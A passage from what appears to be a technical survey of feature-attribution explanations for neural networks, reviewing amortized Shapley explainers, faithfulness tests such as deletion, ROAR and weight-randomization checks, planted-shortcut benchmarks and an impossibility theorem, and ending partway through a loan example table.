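*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends the idea to neural operators, which take whole functions as inputs, such as the temperature at every point of a surface. It trains one explainer on Shapley values at several resolutions so that the explainer can work on grids of different sizes.

*GRAIL* (2026), which applies FastSHAP's objective to time series, reports that its explainer learned to give the average score instead of scoring individual cases when it had no extra input marking the position in the series. The explainer used a convolutional network, which treats every position alike. A milder form of this failure would be harder to notice, because an explainer could give typical scores to unusual inputs and still be right about most inputs.

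### Finding the explanations that are probably wrong

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example from a classifier of Yelp reviews. The classifier labeled a pizza restaurant review negative, and Shapley values from many runs attributed this to "not amazing". The amortized explainer missed that phrase and picked out "Better than".

They propose two ways to flag such cases. One is to train the explainer several times from different random starting points (they used 20) and flag inputs on which the scores disagree. The other is to train another network to predict the explainer's error, using sampled Shapley values as a reference. The table shows the average squared difference from high-quality Shapley values, for all inputs and for the half that ranked as most reliable under these methods.

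| Task | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.014 | under 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | under 0.025 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.11 | under 0.07 |
| Toxicity of short texts | 0.032 | under 0.007 |

For the census and toxicity tasks, the average error in the other half must be at least eight times as high, so the flags are useful there, but less so for the news articles.

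These averages don't show what share of explanations are wrong, and an explanation with a small squared error can still rank the features very differently. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on restaurant reviews, using only 25 samples each time. The squared difference between runs rounded to zero, but the correlation between their word rankings was 0.04. With 200 samples, two runs shared only about one of their top five words.

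Their amortized explainer takes less than 0.05 seconds per review, compared with about 3.5 seconds for those 200 samples, and always gives the same scores for the same text. This is convenient, but running it again can't reveal its mistakes, whereas differing results from two KernelSHAP runs warn the user that the scores are unreliable.

For flagged inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate new Shapley estimates from a modest number of runs and blend them with the explainer's scores:

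final scores = λ × explainer's scores + (1 − λ) × sampled scores

They set λ separately for groups of inputs with similar uncertainty. Combining the sampled scores with the explainer's was more accurate than using either alone, even on tasks where the sampled scores were worse than the explainer's. Repairing 20% of the Yelp explanations made the rankings for the worst 4% better than those for the worst 10% had been before.

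The flags only detect departures from Shapley values. If a poor baseline makes those values misleading, the flags won't detect the problem in an explainer that reproduces them perfectly.

### Training on the faithfulness tests

DeepFaith tries to avoid dependence on any one explanation method. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, first explain each training input with several existing methods, such as occlusion and Grad-CAM++. They discard near-duplicates and keep only explanations that reach a threshold on all ten of their faithfulness metrics. The explainer then learns to reproduce these explanations. It also learns to maximize the correlation, over many sets of features, between

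- the total score of the features in the set, and
- the change in the target network's output when that set is removed.

They prove that scores with the highest possible correlation for every collection of sets would also be the best on all ten metrics. But the proof assumes that such scores exist, and for some networks they don't. Suppose a network answers "disease" only if it finds a shadow or a nodule on the lung and also a letter or a date in the corner, and an X-ray contains all four. Removing both lung clues changes the answer, and so does removing both printed ones. Removing the shadow and the letter doesn't change it, and neither does removing the nodule and the date. The proof requires each pair that changes the answer when removed to have a higher total score than each pair that doesn't. No scores can meet this requirement, because the first two pairs contain the same four clues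 as the other two, so their scores add up to the same total.

Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the highest overall score on the ten metrics. That is an achievement, since these metrics often conflict, but it mainly shows that the explainer learned what its training rewarded, and isn't an independent test of faithfulness. DeepFaith used all ten metrics to choose its training examples, and its training maximizes the kind of correlation that four of them measure. The competing methods were not fitted to the metrics in this way.

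High scores of this kind can also come from explanations that reveal nothing about the network. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words most typical of that prediction, without examining how the classifier used them. EVAL-X still recovered the right label for 84% of reviews from ten words, compared with the classifier's accuracy of 92.5% on the full text.

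In another experiment, they added a component that recognises texts with words missing and changes the classifier's confidence only on those texts. A standard metric measures how far confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, although the classifier still gave the same answers on ordinary reviews. DeepFaith doesn't tamper with the target network, but several of its metrics also depend on a network's output when parts of its input are missing.

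A fairer comparison would score the results on metrics that were not used in the filtering or the training. A stronger one would use a target network known in advance to rely on certain features, such as a classifier built to respond only to the printed letter, and check whether the explainer gives the letter the highest score.

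## How can an explanation be tested when nobody knows the true reasons?

Nobody has a list of the features that an ordinary trained network relies on, so there is no right answer to compare an explanation with. Asking people which explanation they prefer measures only plausibility, and it is too slow for comparing thousands of settings, as *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out. Researchers have therefore designed tests around properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, removing the features that the explanation ranks highest should change the network's output. But a wrong explanation can pass most of these tests, and a correct one can fail some of them.

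### Removing pixels in order of importance

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE, removes pixels in order of their attribution scores, and the insertion test adds them in the same order to an image that contains only the baseline. If the ranking is right, the network's score should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is roughly the average score over all the steps:

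area = (f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_L)) / (L + 1)

Here x_k is the image after k steps. Some researchers report the area over the deletion curve instead, which is f(x₀) minus this average.

The X-ray with both clues has three patches. The score is 0.9 before we delete anything, 0.9 after we delete the shadow, 0.1 after we also delete the letter, and 0.1 after we also delete the background, so the area is 0.5. The table compares this ranking with two worse ones.

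| Ranking, most important first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, letter, background | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shadow, background, letter | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Background, shadow, letter | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The second ranking puts the letter last but gets the best possible insertion score, because the shadow alone brings the output to 0.9. The deletion score reveals this mistake but doesn't distinguish the second ranking from the third, which puts the useless background first. Only the difference between the two areas distinguishes all three rankings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its measure of faithfulness. It also presents a method that optimizes the two areas directly, so a high score for that method is partly to be expected, as with DeepFaith.

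Both tests ignore the size of the attribution scores. An explanation that gives the shadow 0.8 and the letter 0.01 does as well as one that gives each of them 0.4.

The results also depend on the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explanation methods for one image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Setting an input to zero changes the score by the weight times the input's value, so occlusion and RISE give the best possible ranking of the inputs. Adding random noise to an input changes the score by an amount that depends on the weight and not on the input's value, so the best ranking comes from the plain gradient, which measures how much the score responds to a tiny change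 in each input.

The insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines, but this is less reassuring because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far off-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to ordinary ones. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion gives high scores to whatever brings the image back to something the network recognises in the fewest steps. They also found that, for most of the baselines, the classifier confidently assigned a class to images containing only the baseline.

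A simpler test changes one feature at a time. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), an explanation passes if changing the feature it ranks highest moves the output more than changing the feature it ranks lowest by the same amount. Even a perfect explanation of the X-ray with both clues would fail, because removing either clue alone doesn't change the output.

The same work also compares networks that perform about equally well. If two networks have different top features according to their explanations, each network should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other network is. Suppose one hospital classifier uses only the shadow and another uses only the letter. They may give identical outputs on the hospital's own X-rays, but changing one clue at a time would show whether the explanations had assigned the right clue to each.

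### Removing pixels and training again

A falling score in the deletion test could mean that the removed pixels were important or that the network performs poorly on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They applied an explanation method to every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A new network learns to treat the average colour as uninformative. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels can't have contained much indispensable information.

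The original classifier was 76.7% accurate on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the classifier rather than from lost information.

Random removal also provides a baseline. If an explanation method finds important pixels, removing them should lower the new network's accuracy more than removing random ones. The table gives the accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels and retraining, averaged over five networks.

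| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.4% |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, and Guided Backprop discards negative values while calculating the gradient. Both did worse than chance, as did the plain gradient. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

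The shape of a heatmap may explain part of this difference. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that the smoothest maps did slightly better than its own method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A new network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, which is harder when a whole block is missing. A method can therefore score better by removing blocks without being any better at finding what the target network uses.

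ROAR has a more basic problem, which is that it tests a new network, while the explanation is about the old one. In the hospital where half of the X-rays have both clues and half have neither, suppose that only the patients in the first half are sick. The target network uses only the letter, and an explanation correctly highlights it. If we remove the letter from every X-ray and retrain, the new network learns to use the shadow and is still 100% accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. An explanation that highlights both clues gets the best possible score, because removing both lowers accuracy to 50%, even though the target network never used the shadow.

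Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is partly why they removed different shares of the pixels. In an artificial task where only four of 16 features were informative, ROAR correctly showed that a ranking with those four last was poor, because accuracy didn't fall until the other 12 were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the same ranking look good. ROAR is therefore a reasonable test of whether a method finds information that matters for the task. A doctor can't use it to check whether one particular explanation is right, and it requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 methods on three collections of images took 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

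### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A heatmap that explains what the original network learned should change in both cases.

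The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network. The failure is serious because an engineer looking for a mistake in a network would see much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything.

The results for integrated gradients were less clear. After several layers of randomization, the heatmaps still showed the shape of a bird, but the positive and negative scores had been scrambled. The old and new maps look similar if one ignores the signs, but with the signs included, their correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as randomization begins.

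Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network's heatmap may highlight it. The maps before and after training would then be similar because both are right. They designed tasks that rule this out, including one with images that each contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In their examples, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a clearly different map for a network with random weights.

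So Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. The examples make it harder to reject the method altogether, though they don't show that it is reliable on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues saw it fail. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both methods they tried passed it on their tasks.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that Guided Backprop does poorly in the randomization test but beats the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the highest-ranked regions of the image are blurred. They give two reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomization.

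One problem is that a method that produced a new map of random noise each time would get an excellent score. Two such maps have almost nothing in common, so the method would appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradient heatmaps are often noisy, which could explain part of their success.

A network with some random layers still behaves partly like the original. If the output of the early layers doesn't depend on a patch of grass, random weights in the later layers can't make the network's output depend on it. Many image networks also have skip connections, which copy an activation past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in such a network, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should change only a little in that case.

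They accept the basic idea but recommend using the test only to decide whether an explanation changes when the network's weights are randomized. This seems right, but even a clear pass is weak evidence. In the hospital example, an XNN that had picked out the shadow when the target network used the letter would pass easily, because randomizing the target network's weights would change the activation the XNN reads.

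Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested gradient heatmaps, not the perturbation methods of the observer approach. Perturbation methods compute their scores from the network's outputs, so we expect them to pass when those outputs change. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomized all the weights of a small network, and every method it compared passed.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried the test on a method that hides random parts of the input. When the network was randomized layer by layer, starting from the output, the correlation between the old and new maps stayed between −0.24 and 0.28. Randomizing a single layer had less effect, and for one layer the correlation was 0.92. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the method missed a real change there or that layer made little difference to the result.

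For an amortized explainer, the result depends on whether the explainer is retrained for the test. FastSHAP's explainer takes only the input, so randomizing the target network wouldn't change its scores unless the explainer were also retrained on the randomized network's outputs.

### When two methods disagree

Many people who use explanations at work run several methods and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always compared several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but 24 of the 25 thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

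Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top k that both explanations include.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that both put in the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share that both include with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share with the same position and the same sign.

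Suppose one explanation of a refused loan lists income, debt and age, in that order, and another lists debt, income and savings. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0. The other two measures are computed over a set of features that the user chooses. They are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models of tabular data, text and images. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels. Disagreement tended to increase with the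 number of features.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they had to say which they would rely on, if either. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%.

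Their reasons had little to do with the network. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or its publication date, in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in another 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which is dangerous when the network relies on something absurd.

Krishna and colleagues also report how people resolve disagreements in their everyday work, though only 14 people answered. Twelve of them (86%) described either personal rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, and the other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

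Two methods can disagree and both be right. For the X-ray with both clues, occlusion gives each clue 0 and Shapley values give each 0.4, and each result is a correct answer to a different question. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because the explanations rest on different assumptions.

Agreement between methods is not strong evidence that their explanations are right either. RISE, the unweighted linear fit and Shapley values all treated the two clues equally, but each gave the same scores whether the network needed only one clue or both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective, so that engineers can adjust how much a network's explanations disagree. This trained agreement is not independent support for the explanations. Agreement is more informative when the methods make different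 assumptions and nobody has trained the network to make them match.

### Same explanation, same answer

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a formal measure of faithfulness that doesn't require altering any inputs. Write f(x) for the class that the network gives to input x, and e(x) for the explanation. They define two properties, using other inputs x′ from the data on which people will use the network:

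- consistency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x
- sufficiency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′

Suppose a network labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires other photographs with this explanation to get the same label. Sufficiency requires every photograph with a zebra to get that label, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". This differs from the earlier meaning of sufficiency, which involved keeping some features of one input and replacing the rest.

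One study tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews for a linear sentiment classifier. The Anchors method searches for a rule under which the prediction usually stays the same.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
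| All words | 0 | 0 |

The first three results are in a sensible order, but the zeros in the last row are misleading. Highlighting the whole review is perfectly consistent and sufficient, because two identical reviews always get the same label. The estimate is 0 because no two reviews were identical, so there was nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no amount of data can fix this problem if every explanation is unique. Two explainers could then look identical on any finite sample, even if one had a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

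This is a practical problem for attribution scores, which rarely repeat exactly. SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory, but its estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets. Making the scores coarser raised the estimate to as much as 0.95 on census data, but to no more than 0.35 on a chess dataset.

SHAP's perfect consistency is also less impressive than it sounds. Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. Scores that divided this total equally among all the features, whether or not the network used them, would be just as consistent.

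Sufficiency is harder to satisfy, but a wrong explanation can also score well on it. At the hospital where the shadow and the letter always occur together, "contains a shadow" has a sufficiency of 1 even if the network uses only the letter. At another hospital, where only a quarter of the X-rays with a shadow have a letter, the same explanation would have a sufficiency of 0.25. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that faithfulness in their sense depends on the data, and recommend checking it again wherever people use the explanations. When they split the census data into two populations, Anchors was the most consistent method in one and SHAP in the other.

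### Do different metrics favour the same methods?

If these metrics all measured faithfulness well, they should usually rank explanation methods in the same order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested this using four explanation methods and an edge detector on a small image classifier. It treated the metrics like psychological tests, which should give similar results when different examiners use them.

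When they deleted the most important pixels first, the best method was the gradient multiplied by the input if they filled the deleted pixels with the average colour, and SHAP if they used random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, a good explanation should have kept the score high, and the edge detector was among the best. It rates large areas of uniform colour as unimportant, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information.

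For SHAP, images with better results in the first test tended to have worse ones in the second, with a correlation of 0.77 between the average falls in score. One reason is probably that the classifier's confidence in some images drops sharply no matter what is removed. If so, the metric partly measures how fragile the classification is rather than how good the explanation is.

The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest value for any metric was 0.48. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

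Newer metrics haven't settled how to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a predictor and measures how well that predictor reproduces the target model's outputs on new data. It compares this metric with five established ones on the same explanations. Of these, faithfulness correlation is the closest in purpose. It removes random groups of features and checks whether removing groups with higher total scores changes the output more.

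The rank correlation between these two metrics was 0.63 across all datasets and models, but 0.45 within a single dataset, model and split of the data. The lower figure matters more to someone choosing an explanation method, because they already have a particular model and dataset. The correlation with infidelity, which measures how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of small random changes to the input, was similar at 0.43. The metrics overlap, but not enough for one to replace another, so the method that scores best on one could easily be beaten on another.

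## Do the methods find features that a network is known to use?

For some networks, researchers know some of the features the network uses, because they confirmed them by experiment or trained the network to depend on them. One clear success for the methods is the COVID-19 classifier that used a printed letter.

In *iGOS++*, Khorram, Lawson and Li used heatmaps to explain a network trained on 13,786 chest X-rays. Some of the heatmaps focused on printed characters, such as a letter "R", instead of the lungs. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that Grad-CAM's maps are much coarser and pointed only to the chest in general. A doctor might well have accepted such a map because of what *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias.

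A mask can also lower the score by disrupting the network, so the heatmap alone couldn't show that the classifier relied on the letter. The team therefore tested the letter directly. When they kept only the 6% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, which showed the "R", the classifier labelled the image "COVID-19" with 43% confidence. When they pasted printed text onto a blurred image, the label changed from "normal" to "COVID-19". Only the text had changed, so it must have caused the new label.

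This shows that text can be enough when the lungs are blurred, but not that text would outweigh healthy lungs in a sharp X-ray or that the classifier needed the text for patients with visible disease.

Removing the characters from the data raised recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, from 91.85% to 94.49%. Precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct, hardly changed. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 93.81% to 95.08%. These figures come from validation images in the same dataset, so they are weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform at another hospital.

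In an article from Oregon State University, Fuxin Li said, "With a black-box network, you'd never know that was the case." The heatmap led to the idea of testing the letter, but the decisive experiment needed only the classifier's outputs.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. A white letter on a dark X-ray is very conspicuous, so a heatmap might highlight it even for a network that ignored it. The paper therefore questions a case that seems to show that heatmaps reveal what a network has learned. In that case, researchers noticed that a heatmap for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and then found that the watermark was specific to one class. Testing whether heatmaps show what a network uses requires some networks that are known to use a feature and others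 that are known not to.

### Planting a feature that the network has to use

Printing a letter on the X-rays of sick patients doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the network could still rely on the lungs. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) rule this out by first removing any relationship between the images and their labels. For X-rays, this would mean relabelling every image by a coin flip, then printing a letter on each image newly labelled "disease". The lungs now contain no information about the label, so a network that ignores the letter will be right about half the time. A network that is 95% accurate must therefore be using the letter.

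An earlier benchmark lacked this step. It placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class perfectly, and assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so highlighting the animal wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The experiment used 100 networks trained on pairs of easily confused bird species. Each network's training images contained one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring around the edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of noise. For the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region where the artefact could appear, even in images without the artefact, since its absence is also a clue.

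LIME was the only perturbation method in the test. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP that estimates its scores from gradients instead of running the network on subsets of features. This version of SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the right region. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%, and SHAP got about halfway from there to a perfect score.

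No method worked consistently for all five artefacts. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using these words. A network's attention weights set how much each word contributes to its internal summary of a text, and many people treat them as an explanation. But only 8.6% of the attention went to the planted words, which made up 7.9% of the text.

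Rationale models, which pair a selector with a predictor like L2X and INVASE, did much better. In nearly every setting, the selectors chose the planted words almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were decoys. Here the selectors chose some decoys and missed some real clues, although the predictors were still over 97% accurate.

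Sarpong and Commey describe another protocol for text, in which researchers plant particular words as shortcuts, verify that the trained network uses them, and check whether an explanation ranks them near the top.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

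Before testing any explanations, Adebayo and colleagues used the observer approach to check whether a network had learned the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the answers switched to the shortcut's class, they counted the network as using the shortcut. They called a network normal if less than 10% switched for every shortcut and class they tried.

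All four attribution methods tested are gradient methods, so the results don't directly apply to occlusion, LIME or KernelSHAP. The table gives the average similarity between heatmaps for the hand X-rays and the tag. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
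| Normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks against each other, on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. For the dogs, the plain gradient's heatmaps were closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). So a bright spot on a hospital tag is poor evidence that a network relies on the tag, at least with these methods.

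The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps wouldn't alert this user to the problem. By their rule of thumb, similarities below 0.4 are weak, so three of the methods did produce noticeably different heatmaps for the two networks. But a user with only one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference wouldn't reveal that a tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, and its conclusions are more optimistic about using some kinds of explanation to detect unknown shortcuts.

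None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, perhaps partly because heatmaps show only location.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user supplies, so somebody has to think of the shortcut first.

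The COVID-19 case shows that a heatmap can still expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. The letter was visible, and it appeared in the images that the team explained. Adebayo and colleagues say that attribution methods need both conditions to work, and that the explanation must also be for the class that the shortcut favours. A hospital that checked only X-rays without letters would miss the problem.

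### Birds with removable parts

Planted artefacts show whether a method can find one decisive feature, but not whether it can rank several. To test ranking, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw one without its beak and leave no grey patch. The training data also included birds with missing parts, so these images were not outside the training distribution.

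Removing each part in turn and measuring the fall in the logit gives a reference ranking. The correctness score is

correctness = ½ + ρ/2

where ρ is the average rank correlation between the explanation's scores for the five parts and the actual falls. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including the perturbation methods RISE and LIME. All were weak on correctness. Most identified the important areas fairly well, but not their relative importance. LIME found the relevant parts about as well as integrated gradients, but its scores were a poor guide to how much each part mattered relative to the others. RISE and Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. Integrated gradients had the best average score for correctness, completeness and sensitivity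 to the chosen class among the methods that work on different kinds of network. The ranking of the methods changed from one network to another, so this is weak support for choosing integrated gradients in general.

Some of the poor correctness may come from the reference ranking. Like occlusion, it ranks two parts as unimportant if either alone is enough to identify a species. An explanation that marks both as important, as Shapley values would, therefore scores lower. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring parts one at a time assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately.

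### Later benchmarks

Recent work supports the finding that explanations can miss a shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to specific regions of individual training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches, which conventional attribution methods missed.

Scores can also move in the wrong direction as a network comes to depend on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at four rates and measured each classifier's accuracy on clean images. When this accuracy falls, the classifier is relying less on real features, so their attribution scores should fall too. For PCBM, a method that fits a surrogate to named concepts, the correlation between average score and accuracy should have been strongly positive, but it was −0.84 on photographs of faces. At the highest shortcut rate, the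 classifier's accuracy on clean images collapsed and the surrogate's weights became very large. On a second collection of images, the correlation was −0.28, which was not statistically significant.

Pessimism about finding unsuspected shortcuts applies mainly when people read heatmaps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution over a whole dataset and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the method requires other models for comparison.

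Some of the criticism in this literature uses a different standard of correctness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the right answer. Suppose the brightness of a lung patch depends on both a shadow and the exposure of the X-ray, while the background depends only on the exposure. A network can then isolate the shadow by subtraction:

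lung patch − background = (shadow + exposure) − exposure = shadow

The network uses the background even though the background on its own gives no information about the disease, so a non-zero score for it is faithful to the network. The score misleads only if a doctor takes it to mean that the background is a sign of disease. *Feature salience* also tests whether highlighted features are associated with the right answer, so an explanation can fail its test and still be right about the network.

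### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Benchmarks can show only that particular methods failed on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit, which concerns questions about what happens to the output if one feature of an input changes by a limited amount. For example, someone refused a loan might ask whether to request more or less money.

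The theorem makes four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the attribution scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if a network just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- **A distant baseline:** at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the question is about.
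- **A flexible network:** the network could behave in any given way within that range and quite differently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Occlusion isn't complete, as the X-ray with two clues showed, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Suppose three models each decide on a loan using only the amount requested. The applicant has asked for $5,000, and the baseline is a request for $10,000. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output at $5,000 minus its output at $10,000.

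| Model | Approval at $4,000 | At $5,000 | At $6,000 | At $10,000 (baseline) | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

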